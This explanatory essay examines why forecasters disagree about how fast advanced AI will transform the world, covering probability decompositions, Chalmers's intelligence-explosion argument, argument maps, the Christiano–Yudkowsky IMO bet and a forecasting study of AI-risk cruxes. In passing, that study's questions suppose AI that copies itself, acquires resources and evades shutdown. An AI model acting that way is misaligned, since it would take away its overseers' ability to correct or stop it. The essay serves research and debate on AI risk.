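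Cotra proposed a milestone of this kind in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, after the writer Dean Ball had described Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as basically AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine, but she thought a better definition would be more useful than an argument about the word. Her alternative is a *self-sufficient AI population*, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, mine quartz for silicon and make new chips, and the AI systems would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out.

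Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She likes this milestone because she expects many people who say AGI is already here to find her forecast crazy. Part of the disagreement is about adoption, since an AI population can't be self-sufficient until companies have put AI and robots to work throughout the chip and power industries. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough, because AI companies are already trying to automate their own work. Someone who thinks factories take decades to change would disagree even if they shared her forecast of AI's abilities.

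A more precise word therefore removes a false agreement, and people may find that they are further apart than they thought.

### A disagreement in numbers

Disagreements about which route AI development will take are separate from disagreements about what would happen on each route. For example, suppose an AI company builds strong AGI inside its own data centres on route X, while strong AGI develops through long practice in ordinary workplaces on route Y. Anna and Max both think rapid change has an 80% chance on route X and a 10% chance on route Y, but Anna gives route X itself a 70% chance and Max gives it 10%.

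To get each person's overall forecast, multiply the chance of each route by the chance of rapid change on it, then add the results:

Anna: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

Max: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Anna expects rapid change and Max doesn't, but they disagree only about which route is the right one. Both give rapid change an 80% chance on route X and a 10% chance on route Y. Their overall estimates differ by 42 points because they are 60 points apart on the probability of route X, and the chance of rapid change differs by 70 points between the routes (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42). If they both gave rapid change 50% on route X and 40% on route Y, the same disagreement about the route would put them only six points apart. Different routes can explain a large disagreement only if people expect different routes and those routes lead to very different speeds.

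Now suppose Max thinks hospitals, courts and factories would be slow to use strong AGI even if a company built it, and so gives rapid change only a 30% chance on route X.

| | Anna | Max at first | Max after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of route X | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of rapid change on route X | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of rapid change on route Y | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of rapid change | 59% | 17% | 12% |

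Max's overall forecast falls by only five points because he considers route X unlikely. Someone who saw only the totals would hardly notice that he had changed his mind. But if a company then announced strong AGI, Anna would say 80% and Max would say 30%. That 50-point gap is slightly larger than the 47-point gap between them before they knew the route.

The order in which Anna and Max discuss the parts of their disagreement now also affects how much of the 47-point gap seems to come from the route. If Anna first persuades Max to give route X a 70% chance, his forecast rises from 12% to 24%, so the route seems to account for 12 points. If she first persuades him that strong AGI would bring rapid change, his forecast rises from 12% to 17%, and agreeing about the route then closes the other 42 points.

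### How well the real debate fits

In the first version of their disagreement, Anna and Max differ only about the route. This version resembles the joint statement read at face value. It also resembles the dispute between people who expect better language models to bring a slow takeoff and people who expect a brain-like design to appear suddenly. Many in the first group would presumably accept that an AI which needed only one graphics card and a few more person-years of research would change the world quickly, but they don't expect anyone to invent it.

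But the route is a poor guide to the speed people expect. *AI 2027* argues that the world could change radically within months through enormous amounts of automated research, and people waiting for a brain-like design think it could change just as quickly with hardly any research. Cotra compares forecasts for physical technology that all start from the same AI and still differ enormously in how fast they expect progress to be.

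Several arguments from 2026 also concern how fast AI advances along a single route. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is already transforming research and engineering jobs and that self-improvement is real, but denies that self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees that AI systems are starting to build themselves but disputes that automated AI research leads to superintelligence in every field.

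Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* considers whether a shortage of training data could hold back self-improving AI. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses around 20% of computing power goes into generating data. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way" around the shortage. The people in this debate are arguing about the equivalent of Max's 30%, and they can disagree about that while sharing the same picture of the technology.

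The dispute over whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory at all is harder to classify, but it can be read as a disagreement about how to reach it. The *AI 2027* forecasters see today's models as forerunners of strong AGI and expect companies to get there by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't get there by scaling up language models in the lab, because strong AGI would need feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

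Part of the disagreement, though, is about how to define AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no laboratory test could show that an AI outperforms people at their jobs. For instance, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. If AGI means AI that outperforms people at their jobs, no system could qualify in a laboratory, however capable it was.

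Drexler distinguishes between being able to learn a job and being competent at it. A newly qualified doctor may be able to learn surgery without yet being a competent surgeon. Likewise, an AI could leave the laboratory able to learn any job as fast as the best human, but without having mastered most of them. The joint statement's definition of strong AGI covers both learning and doing, so two people could disagree about whether this AI qualified.

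The remaining factual question is whether a company can produce such a fast learner without years of practice in ordinary workplaces. One reader of the statement in Asterisk asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If AI managed that across many kinds of work, they would have less reason to think strong AGI needs long practice in the real world, and less reason to expect slow change afterwards, since each new job would need less practice too. Max's 10% and 30% should then both go up.

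They might not go up by the same amount. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects but expect widespread adoption to be slower. This puts them closer to the second Max than to the first. News that a laboratory had built strong AGI would settle their argument with the *AI 2027* forecasters about the route, but the two sides would still disagree about how long the rest of the world would take to use it.

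## How to write out the premises of the debate

People who argue only about whether AI will bring rapid change can easily confuse a dispute about the technology with a dispute about how society will use it. Philosophers often avoid this by writing an argument as a list of premises that together imply the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then reject at least one premise, and can say which.

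### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers applied this method to I. J. Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

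1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will arrive before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a human decision not to build such systems. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if "defeater" meant anything that prevents superintelligence.

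He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argued that developers will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Thorstad objects here that the argument's growth assumptions are implausible.

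A debate about speed needs dates and durations in its premises. Someone who expects gradual change could accept all three of Chalmers's premises, because he took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The proportionality thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. In the feedback equation for AI research, software keeps doubling even when r is 0.8, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Chalmers supports "soon after" separately, by pointing out that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than a brain.

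Many people deny that intelligence is a single thing that anyone can measure, so Chalmers also restated the argument without that word. His restatement needs only one ability that helps to create systems with more of it, and a second ability that people care about and that rises along with the first. Programming might be the first and scientific research the second. This version can fail if programming ability stops amplifying itself, if science doesn't improve along with programming, or if nobody uses the ability. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones is a reason to expect science to lag behind programming.

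Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he called his attempt to make sceptics name the premise they rejected "partially successful". Of the seven commentators who wholeheartedly rejected an intelligence explosion, only three engaged with his arguments in detail. None of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis, although he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

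### A modern argument in six premises

Chalmers's argument ends with the creation of superintelligence, but this debate is also about what happens to the rest of the world. The version below combines arguments about both. The dates and durations are illustrative, and each premise assumes the ones before it are true.

1. By 2035, AI will be able to do all the work of AI research.
2. Companies will promptly use it for that, and no law, war or shortage will stop them.
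3. Within two years, automated research will produce at least ten years' worth of AI progress at the 2025 rate.
4. The resulting AI will outperform top experts at most other work, including work whose results are hard to check.
5. Within three more years, this AI will make world output double in a single year.
6. When AI first becomes able to do all AI research, world output will still be growing at close to its usual rate.

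The conclusion is that, starting by 2035, the world economy will take about five years or less to go from nearly normal growth to doubling in a year.

| Premise | Continuity view | Research-feedback view | Slow-diffusion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do all AI research by 2035 | Leaves open | Accepts, though dates vary | Doubts |
| 2. Companies use it and nothing stops them | Leaves open | Usually assumes | Leaves open |
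| 3. Ten years of progress in two | Leaves open | Accepts | Doubts |
| 4. The ability extends to most other work | Leaves open | Accepts | Doubts |
| 5. The economy transforms within three years | Leaves open | Usually accepts | Rejects |
| 6. Growth is near normal beforehand | Christiano rejects | Leaves open | Accepts |

Supporters of the research-feedback view reject none of these premises, since most of the premises come from them. Supporters of the slow-diffusion view disagree with them most strongly on premise 5, about the economy.

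Christiano rejects premise 6 because he expects weaker AI to have transformed the economy already. DeepMind's version of the continuity view concerns only capability, so someone who holds it could accept all six premises. None of them requires a sudden jump. People who expect a new, brain-like algorithm to cause a jump would need a different argument that replaces premises 1 to 3 with a discovery.

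### What kind of claim each premise is

Premises also differ in what it would take to settle them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises into five types. The examples in the table come from the debate about speed.

| Type | Example | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | World output grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s | Better data |
| Forecast | AI will be able to do all AI research by 2035 | Evidence as it accumulates |
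| Causal | A shortage of chips for experiments slows automated research | Studies and tests |
| Definitional | An AI that can learn any job, but hasn't yet, counts as AGI | Translating between people's terms |
| Evaluative | Societies shouldn't let AI run large experiments on people | Negotiation |

To find out which types of premise divide people, Koçak and colleagues studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The final version contained 1,943 conclusions, and about three quarters of them relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated, but only 9% of their factual claims.

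The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and looked for incompatible premises. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling another one wouldn't resolve it. On whether AI threatens human survival, the models found contradictions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs they compared. Causal claims made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%, although forecasts were only 11% of the premises. Factual claims were 39% of the premises but 19% of the roots. On jobs, forecasts made up 48% of the roots, largely because people disagree about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did.

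The clearest finding about takeoff comes from comparing two AI researchers, Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently. The models found seven disagreements between the two, three of which were roots. One root was whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four other disagreements followed from it, including whether developers can make AI safe by adding protections step by step.

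That root may not be a real disagreement, because the two premises could both be true. LeCun's was that superintelligence will emerge through a series of slightly smarter systems. Yampolskiy's was that AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself, and come into contact with malicious people. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked only what the models extracted, not how the models compared it, and the percentages depend on both steps.

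By this scheme, premises 1, 2 and 6 of the rapid-change argument are forecasts, and the other three are forecasts that rest on causal claims. None is a value judgement, so someone could share Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to rushed experiments on people and still expect governments to allow them once AI seemed able to cure cancer. Values can, however, affect the forecasts people make.

### Assumptions about history and intelligence

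Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the important disagreements lie deeper, in beliefs about history and technological change that technical expertise can't settle. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Fisher and Severini identify three non-technical questions that separate the two camps:

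- Can intelligence exist without biology?
- Over what time frame should people predict technology?
- What shape does technological change take in the long run?

The question about biology bears on premise 1, but Chalmers avoids much of it by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. A machine that does all the work of AI researchers could transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

The time frame matters more, because predictions about the coming decade need different evidence from predictions about the coming centuries. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He could defend the first prediction by arguing that such AI is possible, but Premise 1 needs evidence about how fast current systems are improving.

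The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes an influential argument that technological progress as a whole stays exponential. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but says that each technology prepares the way for a steeper successor. Someone who expects AI to be one more S-curve, with no steeper one to follow, can look at the same history and predict a plateau.

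Fisher and Severini also describe an early cautionary example of such extrapolation. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Measurements can help answer these questions, so calling them non-technical goes too far if it implies otherwise. Premise 3, about the speed of automated research, depends partly on r, which researchers can estimate from data. But Fisher and Severini are right that somebody has to choose which stretch of history to extrapolate from, and researchers can't make that choice just by measuring today's AI.

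The word "intelligence" hides another assumption. It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes intelligence in both senses, but the second sense also includes the instruments, factories and fuel.

People who think individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck on growth expect growth to explode when AI surpasses humans at thinking, with the economy perhaps doubling every few months or weeks. People who see thinking as one bottleneck among many expect growth to continue roughly as before, because manufacturing and energy would still limit it.

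Supporters of the second view point out that human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, but better tools and shared knowledge have enormously increased people's collective abilities. They add that computers have been far better than humans at calculation for decades, yet average world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. This slowdown fits both views, because weak links like those in Jones and Tonetti's model could hold growth down for decades before it explodes.

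Some people combine the two pictures. Hanson expects explosive growth, but from a whole economy of AI systems and tools.

### Maps of the debate

A numbered list puts each premise in only one argument, but in a real debate many arguments share premises, and some conclusions can be reached in several ways. Several groups have therefore drawn the debate as a diagram.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes one of the most ambitious attempts to write out the debate's premises. The project used published arguments and advice from experts to expand an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. In the expanded diagram, boxes stand for claims or questions, and an arrow from one box to another means that the answer to the first should affect the probability of the second.

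The project's map of takeoff, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains, treats a sudden jump and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. Once human-level AI exists, three conditions are enough for a software explosion on this map:

- Further improvements don't become harder at a steeply rising rate.
- There is no ceiling on intelligence just above the human level.
- Progress depends mainly on how intelligent the researchers are, rather than on slow physical processes.

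These break premise 3 of the rapid-change argument into parts that people can investigate separately. The first is close to the question of what r is, and the third includes whether experiments would run short of computing power.

In the map, the argument for a jump depends on how many breakthroughs remain. If only a few do, the last one may solve a large part of the problem at once. Even a small final step could cause a jump if nothing works properly without it. For example, a simulated brain that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. The argument is weak here because the team had not decided what counts as a breakthrough.

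The map lets its users summarise well-known positions as sets of answers.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human-level AI, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Many comparably powerful systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic growth afterwards | Keeps accelerating, with no significant doublings on the way | Keeps accelerating, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |

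Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, so their long argument over takeoff is mostly about what happens before the explosion. Hanson and the sceptic give the same answers to all three yes-or-no questions, yet Hanson expects the economy to double many times faster. The map therefore includes a separate estimate of the growth rate, starting from how much growth sped up after the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

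MTAIR produced a structure for probabilities and initial software for entering them. Filling in such a large model by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that uses AI to extract probabilistic models from written arguments.

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, made something smaller that anyone can use on a website. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, wanted a structure that people could accept whatever their worldview, so they built it from the rule of probability behind Anna's and Max's forecasts:

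P(E) = P(A) · P(E | A) + P(not A) · P(E | not A)

E is a catastrophe, and A is a claim, such as that AI makes the catastrophe more likely. P(E | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if A is true. The tree then splits the AI-driven cases by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. It splits the single-AI cases by whether that AI understands the danger and whether it expects the harm to happen.

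Users enter their own probabilities, and the site shows how much each one affects the total. It can also compare two people by replacing one person's answer to a single question with the other's. This sometimes moves their totals further apart. If a pessimist is more optimistic than an optimist on one question, adopting the optimist's answer makes the pessimist's total more pessimistic.

While splitting up the cases to build the tree, Herrington and colleagues noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want to cause harm. This led them to think it much more likely than before that a powerful, well-intentioned AI would cause a disaster by mistake.

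The map is less useful for the debate about speed. One commenter noticed that it doesn't include the question of whether takeoff will be fast or slow. Someone pointed out in reply that users can change the time frame, but the date of a catastrophe is different from the length of a takeoff.

Diagrams without probabilities have a different weakness: they can show who has answered whom, but not whether the answers are any good. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a personal project, represents Chalmers's third premise and the objections to it in a formal notation in which arguments can defeat one another. At first the software finds two consistent outcomes, one in which the premise stands and one in which the objections do. Adding Chalmers's replies shifts the result in his favour, a new objection about rising complexity shifts it back, and his answer to that objection restores the tie.

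### Which premise accounts for the gap

Giving each premise a probability helps show where people disagree most. Suppose Ruth and Leo reduce the rapid-change argument to three premises. Each of them estimates the probability of every premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and then multiplies the three estimates to get the probability of the conclusion.

| Premise | Ruth | Leo | Ruth's figure divided by Leo's | Natural logarithm | Share of the gap |
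|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by 2035 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.118 | 5% |
| AI progress then speeds up sharply | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.143 | 0.134 | 6% |
| The wider world then changes within a few years | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 1.946 | 89% |
| Conclusion | 0.504 | 0.056 | 9 | 2.197 | 100% |

Ruth thinks the conclusion is nine times as likely as Leo does, and this factor is the product of the three ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each premise can be given a share of the gap. The premise about the wider world accounts for 1.946 of the total 2.197, or about 89%. If Ruth and Leo spend their time arguing about AI research, they are addressing the other 11% of the gap.

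In percentage points, the share of the gap that a premise explains depends on who changes their figure. If Ruth adopts Leo's figure for the wider world, her forecast falls from 50.4% to 7.2%, which closes 96% of the gap. If Leo adopts Ruth's, his forecast rises from 5.6% to 39.2%, which closes 75%. On the log scale, the share is the same either way, but the difference between 1% and 0.1% counts as much as the difference between 90% and 9%.

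Each person can use the same numbers to decide what to investigate. If Leo becomes ten points more confident that AI will automate AI research, his forecast rises by only 0.7 points. Ten more points of confidence in the premise about the wider world would raise it by 5.6. News from AI laboratories should therefore barely affect his forecast unless it also bears on adoption.

### Objections to taking arguments apart

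Premises often depend on one another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory can build strong AGI and a 50% chance that businesses will adopt it quickly. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 25%. If both depend entirely on whether AI can learn a new job from a few examples, they are true or false together, and the chance that both are true is 50%.

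The math works if people estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, but they then have to imagine a world quite unlike their own. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), which splits the subject into three theses, warns that this kind of division can hide important connections. A map can show these connections as arrows, but people then have to estimate each arrow too.

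A long list of premises can also make almost any conclusion look unlikely. Multiplying six premises at 90% each gives 53%, and multiplying twenty gives 12%. A sceptic could therefore lower the result just by splitting the argument into more premises.

Part of the answer is again to make each probability depend on the earlier premises. Someone who imagines a world in which the first nineteen premises are true should often find the twentieth nearly certain. Several arguments may also support the same premise. Chalmers notes that a single sound argument for human-level AI is enough, so doubts about the argument from evolution don't matter if the argument from simulating the brain works. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is.

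Writing out the opposite case also helps. If the argument for rapid change has six premises at 80% each, they multiply to about 26%. An equally detailed argument for slow change, with the same numbers, also comes to 26%. If the two can't both be right, almost half of the probability is left for futures that neither argument describes.

That leftover probability matters because a conclusion can come true in a way the listed premises don't cover. Suppose Ruth and Leo agree that even if their three-premise argument fails, there is a 10% chance of rapid change for some other reason, such as a new kind of algorithm. Ruth's forecast rises to 55% and Leo's to 15%, so hers is now less than four times his instead of nine times.

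The Safety Camp tree guards against omissions by splitting each case into a claim and its negation, so every possible future falls under some branch. The builders' discovery about well-intentioned AI shows that a route can still go unnoticed inside a branch. A question can also seem too obvious to ask. *are we locked into p doom*, by another participant in the project, describes a tree with two questions about policy and continued development whose answers could seem so certain that giving them probabilities was almost meaningless. Chalmers thought that unwillingness to build such systems, or a decision to prevent them, was most likely to stop an intelligence explosion, so Premise 2, that nothing will stop the companies, is open to dispute even though it is easy to treat as certain.

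The hardest objection to answer is that some worldviews don't break into separate claims. Two commenters thought the Safety Camp's questions about what a dangerous AI understands were irrelevant to the risk, though the builders considered them important. Similarly, someone who thinks intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation and its tools may find premise 4, about AI outperforming experts, badly framed rather than false, so any probability they gave it would mean little.

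Rewriting the premise can sometimes help, as when Chalmers replaced intelligence with specific abilities. Another option is to ask both sides to predict the same observable outcome, such as the time between a company automating its research and world economic growth passing 10% a year. They can answer without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Even then, two people can give the same number for different reasons. Both might give rapid economic change a 10% chance, one because regulators move slowly and the other because factories take years to build. If governments halved approval times, only the first would have much reason to change the forecast, so anyone comparing the numbers also needs to know the reasons behind them.

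## What happened when opponents tried to locate their disagreement

Between 2021 and 2025, people on opposite sides of this debate made four serious attempts to find the premises that divided them: a bet, a two-month search for cruxes, a published dialogue and a joint statement.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in an online chat in the autumn of 2021, they had trouble agreeing on what would count as evidence. Christiano relied partly on history, in which most inventions have little effect when they first appear. In a later session, another participant, Rob Bensinger, couldn't see why the modest impact of other inventions should bear on whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person without much computing power. He saw the existence of such an algorithm as a fact about the physical world.

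Christiano and Yudkowsky also tried to judge whose view the news supported as it arrived. In October Yudkowsky mentioned something that struck him as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he brought up EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of current AI. The two disputed whether it was a fair test. Such disputes are hard to avoid when people interpret a result after it has appeared.

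Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction they disagreed about in advance. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

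Christiano had started lower, at under 4%, but raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough for gold, a computer can solve some kinds of problem almost mechanically, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set of problems. He kept the lower figure of 4% for an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

They scored the bet in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities for the actual outcome. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), which is 1 bit. No gold medal would earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted both men equally could give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight otherwise. One commenter thought doubling was far too much, and Christiano agreed that people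 could reasonably update less, because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

Before the result was known, the expected information from the bet was very small, about 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's 16% was right and about 0.04 bits if Christiano's 8% was right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't find a better bet because their forecasts differed most about the period just before superintelligence. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with economic growth above 10%. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended, since Yudkowsky expected an ordinary economy until very late. They also looked for a clear disagreement among events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but didn't find one. Christiano didn't expect a decisive test: "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

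In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI's model worked under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Yudkowsky won on the substance, but commenters still argued over the terms, because he and Christiano had sometimes spoken of an AI built before the contest and sometimes of an ability that existed by the end of 2025. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same question, Christiano clarified that he had meant an AI built before the contest.

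The medals were weaker evidence than they seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold. Christiano had written in advance that he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

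The bet also tested when AI would reach a milestone more than whether progress would jump. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a change in his timeline. It was harder to tell whether AI had jumped, because the answer depends on the measure. In 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts, specialised DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems, but people first had to translate them into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a general language model solved five of six within the time limit. It solved only one more problem, but needed much less time and human help.

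### A two-month search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute searched more systematically for the source of the disagreement. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. They were closer on near-term questions, though not necessarily right. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

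Some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't spent long enough on each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The concerned group were researchers, including some in AI safety, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

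Participants debated on a forum and met members of the other group in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. On each call they had to summarise the other person's view and then propose cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four more polished questions. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

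The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could list the other's best arguments in roughly the words the other side used, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

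### How to score a crux

A good crux must have a real chance of going either way, and the answer must matter. The researchers combined the two requirements in a measure called value of information. It starts from how uncertain someone is about an event with probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the value of learning whether C happens is the average fall in uncertainty about U:

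H(P(U)) − [P(C) · H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) · H(P(U | not C))]

In one of the study's examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI could do this by then and fall to about 16% if it couldn't. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty about catastrophe, which was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

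A second measure, value of discrimination, shows whether two people would disagree less once they knew the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Whether that growth will happen is a nearly perfect crux because their whole disagreement is about it, so they would agree by 2030.

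The study found nothing like that. The table gives the median answers to some of its questions. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
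| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

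The question about METR would bring the groups closest together. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%. Even if METR did find those abilities, the sceptics would raise their forecast tenfold, but only to 1%.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think it more than 10% likely that their estimate will be above 1% by 2030, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for the entire 0.1%. People with extreme forecasts therefore have to expect small changes of mind, however open-minded they are.

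The questions may also have been poor. Participants never said how they would react to several surprises at once, which might have changed the sceptics' views much more. The institute got better results in a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, which used structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions. Those that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But only eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were, so the result shows what would change the views of people like them and may not hold for the experts.

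Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they could also be deferring to those people.

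### What the study found about speed

Much of the participants' disagreement about catastrophe turned out to concern the speed of change. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

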